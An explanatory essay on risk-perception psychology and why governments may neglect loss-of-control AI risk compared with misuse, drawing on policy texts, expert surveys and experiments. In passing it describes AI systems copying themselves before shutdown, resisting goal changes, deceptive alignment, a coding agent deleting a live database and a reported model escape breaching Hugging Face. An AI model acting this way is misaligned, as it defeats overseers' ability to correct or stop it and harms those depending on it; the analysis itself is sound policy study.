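# Risk perception and why governments neglect unprecedented AI dangers

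## What do governments do about AI risks, and what is psychology asked to explain?

Risk perception is the study of which dangers people notice, how likely they think those dangers are and how much they want done about them. Psychologists have worked on it since the 1970s, often using floods, nuclear power and terrorism as examples. Some writers on AI now use their findings to explain how governments treat the dangers of advanced AI systems. These writers say officials act fairly quickly against AI-assisted hacking or biological attacks, but slowly against the possibility that people lose control of the systems themselves.

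Misuse risk is the danger that people use AI to do deliberate harm. For example, a gang could use an AI model to write malware that shuts down a hospital's computers. Loss of control is the danger that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, who then cannot reliably correct or stop them. For example, a system could copy itself to outside computers before a planned shutdown and keep running there. An unprecedented risk is one that has never caused harm of the kind or size feared, such as the collapse of a whole country's power supply because of an AI system that nobody can switch off.

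Misuse of AI can be unprecedented too. No one has ever killed a hundred million people with a designed virus, but an official who worries about that can think of Covid-19 or the anthrax letters of 2001. These are historical analogues, past events that people treat as examples of a present danger, even if the resemblance is loose. For loss of control of AI, people had mostly science fiction to draw on until July 2026. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model broke containment that month and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

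The psychological explanation is that officials notice dangers that resemble past ones and feel more urgency when there is an attacker. They also answer for their decisions over short periods, often only until the next election or posting, so they have little to lose from a harm that may come later. Loss of control over AI has almost no precedent, involves no attacker and has no known date. Officials therefore underweight it, giving it less attention and effort than its likelihood and size would justify.

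The links about memory and attackers describe how minds work, but the link about elections would affect even an unbiased official. Every link could be true and the conclusion still be wrong if loss of control were much less likely than misuse, or if officials could do nothing useful about it.

### What governments have done

The example that best fits the chain is the executive order on advanced AI that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called it a marked change from a largely hands-off approach. The order followed reports that Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. The trade publication TechTarget counted the order among the most significant acts of AI governance so far, but added that "it took a cybersecurity scare to produce it."

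The order's contents closely match the scare. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, federal agencies must develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) explain in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that the order also creates a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

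A model that hacked poorly but resisted correction would fall below such a threshold. But a system would probably need hacking skill to get out of its developer's network, so a test for hacking also detects part of the danger from models that resist correction.

The order is limited evidence for a psychological explanation. Its access scheme is voluntary, and it disclaims any intention to license models. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that the president had put off a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier out of concern that a similar policy could dull America's technological edge. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* notes that the White House even denied overseeing AI models at all, on the ground that such overreach would chill speech and innovation. The government was reluctant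 to regulate AI for any reason, and a hacking scare prompted it to take a small step. TechTarget complains that security crowds out fairness, labor and the concentration of power. It does not name loss of control as neglected, and it attributes the imbalance to institutions, because security threats fit existing frameworks and responsibility for them is easier to assign.

The other common example is Britain, which in February 2025 renamed its AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. The announcement focused on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, all harms that people cause deliberately. It expressly set aside bias and freedom of speech, but not loss of control. The new name is weak evidence of neglect, because the institute kept studying loss of control and in July 2025 launched a fund for research on alignment,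 the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend.

Some official texts explicitly name loss of control as a risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to assess their most capable models for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and includes deception, self-replication and resistance to goal changes among the possible sources. California's SB 53, a binding law in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Such an incident could involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon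 of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must also report incidents in which loss of control causes death or injury.

Governments do not ignore loss of control. Both texts list it alongside misuse and leave developers to determine how much risk of either kind is acceptable.

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* sorts more than 1,000 laws, standards and similar texts by the risks they cover, but it does not show that they cover misuse more than loss of control. Among the most covered risks are weaknesses in the security of AI systems, privacy and lack of transparency. Among the least covered are AI welfare and risks from many AI systems interacting. Neither group includes AI systems pursuing their own goals or AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, because "security"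 here means attacks on AI systems rather than attacks that use them. MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that most of the documents are American and that a language model sorted them, with full validation still under way. An earlier round, CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, used a model selected by comparing five candidates with six human reviewers on six documents.

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a forum post from April 2026, informally grades 21 governance instruments on how far they act on each risk. Alignment and control scores 1.04 out of 3, above the average of 0.64 for all risks. Yet monitoring for deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims, gets almost no coverage in any of the 21. These grades depend heavily on the grader, but they fit the European and Californian texts. Official documents often name loss of control, but far fewer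 require anything specific about it.

People disagree about whether, and how much, governments neglect AI risks. Some think governments do far too little about the risk of losing control of AI, while others think this danger is speculative and already gets too much attention.

### How experts rate the same dangers

Judging whether governments underweight AI risks requires an independent estimate of those risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) offers one from a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 people completed all three. It covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100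 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, then assuming that they take "pragmatic", cost-effective countermeasures.

"Catastrophic" meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if nothing changes. Some of the averages were these:

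| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The figure of about 17% is inferred from a reported fall of 8 points to 9%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against adding the numbers together, since the categories overlap. The forecasts also cover harms other than deaths. Axios wrote of a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", but $100 billion in losses would meet the threshold even if nobody died.

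The category "weapons and cyberattacks" matches misuse risk almost exactly. The closest category to loss of control is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines this broadly, as AI whose actions conflict with ethics or with what people want, especially its designers and users. One expert's example was a coding agent that deleted part of a company's live database. The top category, dangerous capabilities, does little to separate misuse from loss of control, because it covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failures.

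The ranking supports only a mild version of the charge of neglect. The experts put misuse ahead of loss of control, so a government that does somewhat more about misuse is in step with them. But the lead is about four percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) includes the estimate for AI pursuing its own goals. These estimates don't support treating loss of control as an afterthought. The experts estimated that countermeasures would cut both risks by a little under half, so there is no obvious sign that they thought loss of control was harder to reduce, though Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work.

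These expert judgments are only a rough yardstick. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues do, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. Panelists also agreed less about risks without a historical record, such as misalignment. Some thought it implausible that current kinds of AI could have goals.

The scale may skew the comparison because its top level includes both a harm just over $100 billion and human extinction. Experts therefore could not use it to show that they thought loss of control, at its worst, would be far more harmful than a cyberattack. Saeri and colleagues add that the thresholds may be easier to picture for security harms than for others. If so, the experts' ratings contain some of the same bias that the psychological explanation attributes to officials. Answers to a separate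 question hint at this bias. All 272 experts could pick the three risks that concerned them most, whatever their specialty. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and AI pursuing its own goals was not among the top five.

### Where the explanation comes from

The idea that minds and institutions mishandle rare catastrophes predates present-day AI. Richard Posner, an American judge known for applying economics to law, set it out in *Catastrophe* (2004), a book about asteroid strikes, bioterrorism, climate change and, more briefly, superintelligent machines. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, credit Posner with a systematic set of reasons for inaction, from the culture and psychology of improbable disasters to the lack of any central world authority. Posner argues that imagining something that has never happened takes effort, which people try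 to conserve. A politician with a few years in office also gains little by preventing a disaster that will probably fall in someone else's term. Posner's account thus already includes both memory and short horizons, and it relies on incentives as much as on psychology.

Posner also quantified neglect by running cost-benefit analysis backwards. If a government spends S each year to remove a danger that would do damage L, it acts as though the yearly probability were about S/L. In a hypothetical case, spending $10 million a year to prevent a loss of $100 trillion implies a yearly chance of one in ten million. If experts put the chance at one in ten thousand, the government looks negligent. The calculation assumes that the money would remove the danger, which is partly plausible for asteroids but a large assumption for loss of control of AI.

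In a 2008 chapter on cognitive biases and global risks, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, drew on laboratory experiments, whereas Posner had argued mainly as an economist. Yudkowsky took one bias at a time and asked how it would affect judgments about the end of the world. For instance, people's concern barely grows with the size of a harm. In one study cited in the chapter, people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds and $88 to save 200,000. Yudkowsky also suggested that experience of small disasters can limit how large a disaster people think possible. The chapter is less one-sided than its later use suggests, because it also covers the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, which would make people overrate a vivid tale of machine takeover.

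The chapter makes a large inference from experiments about bird ponds to government decisions. A later, similar paper, *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, drafted in 2018, acknowledges that many bias experiments had failed to replicate and relies on effects that held up, such as the illusion of control and optimism about one's own prospects. However, it discusses the people who build AI systems, not government officials.

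In "The Tragedy of the Uncommons" (2016), the law professor Jonathan Wiener explains why political systems neglect rare catastrophes. Societies can learn from overfishing and other tragedies of the commons because these hurt people repeatedly, but a catastrophe that happens once, or has never happened, offers no such lessons. Wiener attributes its neglect to unavailability (nothing to remember), mass numbing (feeling less as the number of victims grows) and underdeterrence (courts and voters punish failure afterwards, which is no threat if the disaster would destroy both). The public usually worries more than experts do about dramatic and familiar risks, and Wiener predicts the reverse for "uncommons" risks, which others can test. He also warns that hurried precautions against one catastrophe can make another more likely.

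None of these works relies much on the difference between an attacker and an accident. Separate research supports that part of the argument, and people now combine it with the ideas in these works.

Officials tend to explain governments' neglect of AI risks without mentioning psychology. In 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, companies and civil society. Several called existing governance reactive, and one compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. Nathan and Hyams sorted the obstacles the interviewees described and found short-term incentives, neglected topics and competition between states and firms, but no new obstacles at the level of the individual. The sample is small and people are poor at noticing their own biases, so the interviews cannot rule out psychological causes.

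## How do remembered events shape judgments of what is likely?

The claim that officials neglect loss of control over AI because they remember no cases of it relies on the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) described the shortcut in *Availability* and explored it in ten studies with about 1,500 participants, mostly students.

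### How the heuristic works

People use the shortcut when they face a question they can't answer by counting, such as how often marriages in their town end in divorce. They think of a few divorces among people they know, or sense how easily they could, and treat that ease as a sign of how common divorce is. This usually works, because people meet common things more often and remember them better. It goes wrong when something other than frequency, such as fame or drama, makes cases memorable.

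People are good at judging how easily examples will come to mind. In one study, participants had seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could list in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average estimates correlated at 0.93 with the average numbers people actually listed. Any error therefore comes mostly from the next step, when people treat ease as a measure of frequency.

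The best-known experiment asked 152 people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter. Of the participants, 105 chose first place for most of the letters, and the typical estimate was that a letter appeared there twice as often as in third place. Paying people for accuracy in a variant of the study made no difference.

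Tversky and Kahneman's choice of letters weakens this experiment. All five were consonants that are more common in third place than in first, which is true of only eight consonants. Someone who correctly believed that most consonants are more common in first place would have got all five wrong without considering how easily words came to mind. When Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) tested a wider range of letters in German, people's estimates roughly followed the true frequencies, and availability did not predict their errors.

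The famous-names experiment is more convincing. Participants heard a recording of 39 names. In some lists, 19 were very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 were less famous men; in others, the men were the famous ones. One group then wrote down the names they could remember, while another judged whether the list contained more men or more women. The first group remembered an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. In the second group, 80 of 99 people wrongly thought the sex with the famous names was more numerous.

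### Does ease matter, or the number of examples?

Participants in the famous-names study may have judged by how easily the famous names came to mind, or they may have recalled more of them and judged by the count. An official who worries about cyberattacks because they can list 30 of them is using evidence, although perhaps a skewed sample of it, while one who worries because a single attack comes to mind instantly is relying on a feeling.

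Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, tested whether people judge themselves by how many examples they recall or by how easily they recall them. They asked 40 women at a German university to describe either six occasions on which they had behaved assertively, which was easy, or 12, which was hard. Those who described 12 rated themselves as less assertive, at 5.2 out of 10 on average against 6.3, even though they had produced more examples. Women who described unassertive behavior rated themselves as more assertive after 12 examples than after six. Participants seem to have reasoned that the behavior couldn't be typical of them if examples were so hard to find.

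This first result came from groups of about ten people and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a second experiment with 158 students found the same pattern. In a third, participants listened to meditation music and were told that it helped people recall either assertive or unassertive behavior. When they could attribute the ease or difficulty of recall to the music, the effect reversed, and those who had recalled more examples of assertive behavior rated themselves as more assertive.

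Later attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes a project that repeated 12 experiments with a large, nationally representative sample. All but the assertiveness study succeeded. Weingarten and Hutchinson's *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (2017) combined 263 studies and found a medium-sized average effect. It also found signs that journals had favored positive results, which could account for up to a third of that effect. The feeling of ease explained only a third to a half of it, so the effect must have other causes too, such as people thinking of more counterexamples as they struggled to reach 12 examples.

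The effect is therefore probably real, but smaller and less well understood than the early experiments suggested. This uncertainty does little to weaken the argument about unprecedented risks, because an official who can't recall any case of a disaster has no examples to count and no feeling of easy recall. Both versions of the theory therefore predict a low estimate.

### Events that have never happened

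People cannot judge how likely an unprecedented event is by recalling examples of it. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people instead construct stories that lead from the present to the event. The event seems likely if a convincing story comes to mind and close to impossible if none does. Tversky and Kahneman also thought people would consider only simple stories in which most things stay as they are. "A terrorist asks an AI model how to make a virus" is such a story. A story about loss of control may require that a developer gives a system wide access, monitoring software fails to detect what it is doing, and an attempt to shut it down does not work.

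This part of the theory was speculation. The ten studies were about words, names and puzzles with correct answers, and none was about an unprecedented event.

Earlier experiments had found that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to think it more likely to happen to them. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested what happens when the event is hard to imagine. They told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the familiar symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease. Students who tried to imagine the obscure symptoms thought it less likely than students who had only read about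 them.

If this finding applies to officials, asking them to picture an AI catastrophe could make those who cannot picture one less worried.

More recent studies give less support to the idea that imagining a danger changes how people judge it. Bø and Wolff (2020), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, surveyed tourists in Bergen, Norway, about the effects of climate change. Among 746 people, those who found an effect easier to imagine also tended to think it more likely, with a correlation of 0.44. But this may be because people find it easier to imagine what they already expect. In the main experiment, some participants imagined a specific episode of personally experiencing flooding or extreme temperatures, while others thought about the future in general terms. Both groups rated the risks about equally, even for floods, which Bø and Wolff had chosen as the harder event to imagine. Their earlier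 experiment on terrorist attacks had also found no effect.

*The effect of narratives on perceived antibacterial resistance susceptibility* reports that stories had a similarly weak effect on risk perception in an experiment on antibiotic-resistant bacteria, a danger that, like loss of control over AI, involves no attacker. Stories were no better than plain information at making Dutch medical students feel at risk, and writing a story worked no better than reading one.

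The newer experiments do not directly contradict Sherman and colleagues. The comparison groups in the newer experiments also thought or read about the danger, so the results suggest only that a vivid personal story adds little beyond doing so. Bø and Wolff also measured perceived risk, which combines how likely people think a harm is with how bad it would be. Still, little experimental evidence supports using a gripping scenario to win over a government.

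### Rare events learned from experience

Doctors and parents can disagree about a vaccine even if they know the same statistics. A parent may be alarmed to read that one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain injection, while a doctor may have given that injection for years without seeing a seizure. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) uses this example to introduce an experiment on how people learn about rare events.

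One hundred students at the Technion, a university in Israel, chose between pairs of gambles that paid in points worth two cents each. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons, one for each gamble, and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one for a real payment.

| First option | Second option | Chose the first after reading the odds | Chose the first after trying the buttons |
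|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 points for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 points for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 points for certain | 36% | 88% |

The choice between a certain loss of 3 and a possible loss of 32 most closely resembles a decision about prevention, because a government that pays for precautions accepts a small, certain loss to avoid a large, unlikely one. Most students who read the odds took the certain loss, while most of those who learned them from experience took the gamble.

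Small samples explain much of the difference. Students typically pressed the buttons only 15 times in total before choosing. In the problem with a 10% chance of winning 32, 18 of the 25 students who tried the buttons never saw the prize. Across all six problems, 78% saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its true probability. A small sample is more likely to contain too few rare events than too many. If 1,000 people each drew 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a prize, about 392 would see the prize less often than expected and 323 would see it more often.

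Researchers disagree about whether small samples fully explain the discrepancy. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that they could, as Barron and Ursino (2013) explain in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. On that view, people weigh what they have seen normally but have seen too little. Barron and Ursino argue that people underweight rare events beyond what this sampling error explains. The dispute matters little for officials facing unprecedented dangers, because their problem is having seen too few cases.

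The basic finding has held up better than the assertiveness study. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined earlier experiments and found the same gap between described and experienced risks, though its size varied with the kind of choice. The *Multi-publication data set on experienced-based and description-based risky choice* (2018) contains their data from 28 publications.

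Applying the finding to AI is harder. The "rare" events in the original experiment had probabilities of up to 20%, and the stakes were less than a dollar. More importantly, officials learn about loss of control mainly from descriptions, and people tend to give described rare events too much weight. An official who read and believed the estimate of about 17% in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues would be like the students who read the odds, so these experiments give no reason to expect that official to neglect the danger. Neglect is more likely if officials distrust such numbers, or never see them, and rely on their career experience instead.

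### What a 25-year career can miss

Suppose that a certain disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. The chance of getting through one year without it is 0.98. The chance of getting through a 25-year career is 0.98 multiplied by itself 25 times:

0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60

If many officials worked in separate places that each faced this hazard, about 60% would retire without having seen a case. Those who estimated the danger purely from memory would put it at zero. About 31% would have seen exactly one case, which suggests a yearly rate of 1 in 25, or 4%, twice the true figure. The remaining 9% would have seen two or more and would overestimate the rate even more.

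The average of all these estimates is 2%, which is correct, so a government could fix the errors in individual estimates by pooling records from many places. But officials in one country who face a single national hazard all share the same 25 years. There is a 60% chance that none of them has seen the disaster, in which case pooling their memories doesn't help.

Insurers keep records of past claims. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists availability bias among the problems of the young AI industry and argues that insurers could correct some of its mistakes about catastrophic risks. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes requiring a few leading developers to insure against these risks, ideally through a specialized insurer that they own together. But insurers have no past claims to learn from for a disaster that has never happened.

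A rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace avoids an estimate of zero. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts its chance on the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). For an official who has seen no cases in 25 years, this gives:

(0 + 1)/(25 + 2) = 1/27 ≈ 3.7%

That is nearly double the true 2%, but an estimate of zero is the more dangerous error because it would justify spending nothing on prevention. Laplace's rule assumes that the trials are all alike and that the person making the estimate considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible before looking at the record.

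Neither assumption suits a new technology. With no record at all, the rule gives any disaster a 50% chance. The answer also depends heavily on when the count begins. Counting three years without a catastrophe since the first capable AI agents gives 1/5, or 20%, while counting 70 years since early AI research gives 1/72, or 1.4%. The years are also not alike, because controlling an AI model that writes short paragraphs doesn't show whether anyone can control one that can break into computer networks. Any serious estimate has to use evidence about what current systems can do and how well safeguards work, as well as the number of years without a catastrophe.

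### Floods and insurance

Researchers can study how a disaster changes real decisions by comparing flood records with insurance sales. The geographer Robert Kates studied flood plains in 1962 and found people there to be "very much prisoners of their experience," a passage that Tversky and Kahneman quote. Recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses managers thought worth worrying about. Kates attributed much of the difficulty of flood control to people's inability to imagine a flood unlike any before.

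*Behavioral biases and heuristics in perceptions of COVID‐19 risks and prevention decisions* cites research in which people who had recently been through a natural disaster, such as a flood, often thought the risk of such a disaster was much higher.

The economist Justin Gallagher (2014) used records from across the United States to see whether people act on such feelings. In the year after a large regional flood, the number of flood insurance policies in the affected communities rose by about 9%, then returned to its earlier level over roughly a decade. Policies also increased in communities that escaped the flood but shared a television market with the flooded ones, though the increase was only about a third as large. News coverage could therefore partly replace personal experience.

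This pattern closely matches what the availability heuristic would produce, although Gallagher explained it slightly differently. The purchases best fitted a model in which people learn sensibly from floods but forget old ones, or never hear about them because they moved in later. On either account, protection depends on how recently people experienced a disaster, even though the danger has hardly changed. But these were private purchases by households, whereas a government can write a precaution into law that stays in force after people have forgotten the flood.

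### When availability spreads

Gallagher's television result suggests that memory is partly social. The economist Timur Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein developed this idea in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Stanford Law Review, 1999). They describe a chain reaction in which talking about a danger makes it easier to call to mind and so more believable, which leads more people to talk about it. Some join in because they take other people's concern as evidence. Others do so to protect their reputations, since doubting a popular fear can look callous. Activists, companies and politicians can deliberately start or feed the process.

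One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside a buried chemical dump. In 1978 residents' fears about their health became national news. The government moved families out, and in 1980 Congress passed a law to clean up toxic waste sites across the country. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the alarm went well beyond the evidence of harm.

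The same process can hide a danger. If nobody mentions a risk, people may take the silence to mean it is not serious, and anyone who worries may keep quiet to avoid ridicule. In the early years of HIV, many people thought the disease got less attention than it deserved, partly because of the stigma attached to having it. Campaigners and the US Surgeon General C. Everett Koop later helped bring it much more attention and money.

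Availability cascades make it harder to infer how dangerous AI is from the amount of public concern about it. Intense debate about loss of control could result from good evidence or from a few skilled campaigners. There could be little debate because the danger is small or because officials fear looking foolish. Kuran and Sunstein worried mainly about governments overreacting, which is a caveat for anyone using their work to explain neglect.

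### What to expect before and after an incident

The availability heuristic predicts fairly clearly that, even before a visible incident of AI misuse, officials who remember cyberattacks and the anthrax letters will find AI-assisted versions easy to believe in. Its prediction for loss of control is less clear. Officials have no cases to recall and must rely on scenarios, and the more careful scenarios are complicated, which should make the danger seem remote. But films have given almost everyone a simple story about machines turning on people. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that a film about an accidental nuclear war could make such a war seem more likely, and fiction has occasionally influenced presidents.

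This flexibility makes the explanation hard to test. Its supporters can say that officials ignore loss of control because no real examples come to mind, or that officials worry about it because the films made it easy to imagine. To test the idea properly, researchers would need separate measures of how easily officials can picture each danger and how much they worry about it.

Concern can be expected to rise quickly after an incident such as the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by an OpenAI model, above all about similar events, such as another model escaping a test environment and attacking outside computers. It should rise less for dangers that look different, such as institutions gradually handing over decisions to AI systems that they can no longer check. If officials resemble the people Kates studied, they may also treat the breach as the worst case and prepare for another of the same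 size. Without another comparable incident, their concern should fade over several years, unless they have written it into laws or permanent budgets.

Even an unbiased official should have become more worried after the breach in July 2026, so a rise in concern would not by itself be a sign of bias. Homeowners beside a river with a long flood record learn little from one more flood, but the first serious escape by an AI model is important evidence about what such models can do and how well developers contain them. Governments' later actions will be more revealing than their first response. If governments lose interest while AI models become more capable and safeguards remain unreliable, fading memory will be a plausible explanation.

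## If people dread uncontrolled AI, why would officials neglect it?

People react to a danger's qualities as well as to how easily they remember it. Many feel more uneasy about a nuclear reactor than about a car, even if they know that cars kill far more people. Psychologists study these reactions with the psychometric paradigm, a method in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and researchers use statistics to reduce the ratings to a few underlying dimensions. The findings make it harder to blame psychology for the neglect of loss of control over AI, because that danger seems to have the qualities that usually alarm people.

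### How psychologists mapped fear

Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein reported some of the first results in *Rating the Risks* (1979). Students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a club for business people and a small group of risk experts judged 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. They put the items in order of risk, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item scored 200 was judged 20 times as risky as the lowest.

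The students and the League members ranked nuclear power first, the club members ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it much lower. The experts' scores closely followed estimates of the yearly deaths from each activity, but the other groups' scores followed those estimates only loosely.

Part of the difference came from how participants imagined a disaster. They estimated the deaths from each activity in an average year, then how many times higher the number would be in a disastrous year. For nuclear power, almost 40% gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter gave answers that implied at least 100,000. A major safety study of the time had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year.

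All four groups also rated the hazards on nine scales: whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it kills at once or later, whether those exposed understand it, whether scientists understand it, whether people can control it, whether it is new, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people dread it, and how likely it is to be fatal.

The averages form a table with 30 rows, one for each hazard, and nine columns, one for each scale. Many columns rise and fall together. People who think a risk is voluntary, for example, usually also think it is well known and controllable. Factor analysis replaces such overlapping columns with a few combined scores. The version in *Rating the Risks* starts with a weighted sum of a hazard's nine ratings:

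score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₉z₉

Each z is a rating, rescaled so that all nine scales have the same average and spread, and each w is a weight. A computer finds the weights, within a fixed overall size, that spread the hazards out as much as possible. It then finds a second score that is uncorrelated with the first and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Finally, it rotates the two axes so that each depends mainly on a few of the original scales. The researchers then name each dimension based on the scales that go with it.

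Two dimensions were enough to represent the nine scales. Dread risk is high for hazards that people feel are uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and frightening. Unknown risk is high for those that seem new, unobservable, poorly understood and delayed in their effects. On the best-known map of this kind, in Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), reactor accidents are high on both dimensions. Bicycles are near the opposite corner, because people know them well, feel in control of them and expect their accidents to kill one person at a time.

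Radiation alone does not explain the fear of nuclear power. X-rays also involve radiation, but people in the 1979 study thought they were more familiar, more voluntary and less catastrophic than nuclear power.

Slovic found that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was, the more they wanted its risks reduced and the more they favored strict regulation. He also argued that people treat some accidents as signals about the technology involved. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody, but it led to tighter and more expensive regulation of the whole industry, because many people took it as a sign that nobody fully understood the technology. A train crash that kills dozens, by contrast, may have little effect beyond the families involved.

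### Where loss of control would fall on the map

Loss of control over AI seems to have the traits that make people dread reactor accidents more than bicycles. It is new and by definition uncontrollable, most of the people it could harm have not agreed to the risk, and its worst forms could kill enormous numbers of people. Slovic's findings imply that people would dread it and demand strict rules, and that even a harmless escape by an AI model would cause an outsized reaction, as Three Mile Island did.

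People can evidently find a danger alarming without a precedent, at least when a researcher asks them about it. Slovic's map had DNA technology high on unknown risk and on the dreaded side, although it had never caused a disaster. Nuclear power is a weaker example because everyone who rated it had heard of Hiroshima, so someone who blames memory for the neglect could attribute their dread to that.

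The newness of AI probably adds less to the alarm than the map suggests. In *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) reanalyzed ratings that 175 people had given to 90 hazards, leaving out six, such as terrorism and warfare, that were not products, technologies or consumer activities. People dreaded newer hazards more, but newness made little difference once the analysis accounted for other qualities, such as harm to future generations and the potential for catastrophe. Gregory and Mendelsohn also found that dread differs from perceived risk. People gave higher risk ratings to hazards they expected to kill more people in a year, but did not dread those hazards more.

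A much larger study supports part of the theory. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) introduced the Basel Risk Norms, a set of ratings for 1,004 possible sources of risk. One group of 1,506 people rated how risky or safe each source was, and a separate group of 2,360 rated the sources on nine scales much like those from 1979. The nine scales explained 81.8% of the variance in perceived risk for hazards that the researchers had held back when fitting the model, so the result does not come just from tailoring the model to the data.

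The evidence for the second dimension was weaker. The main dimension was recognizably dread and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk, but the second explained only slightly more of the variation than the third, fourth or fifth. Newness and being unknown to those exposed were tied to dread at least as closely as to the second dimension. Hussain and colleagues suggest that two dimensions may be too few to describe such a wide range of risks. This doesn't undermine the prediction for loss of control, which depends mostly on dread.

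Artificial intelligence is one of the 1,004 items, but the data are a poor guide to current views of it. People rated only the words "artificial intelligence", which could bring to mind a runaway system, a fraudster's tool or a film recommendation. They also answered before ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) used the same approach in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, with 300 Italian workers surveyed in April 2025, about half of them in information technology. The workers rated seven digital hazards, including malware, phishing, identity theft and generative AI. Generative AI was the only one high on both dread and unknown risk. Yet they rated it and internet browsing as the least risky of the seven.

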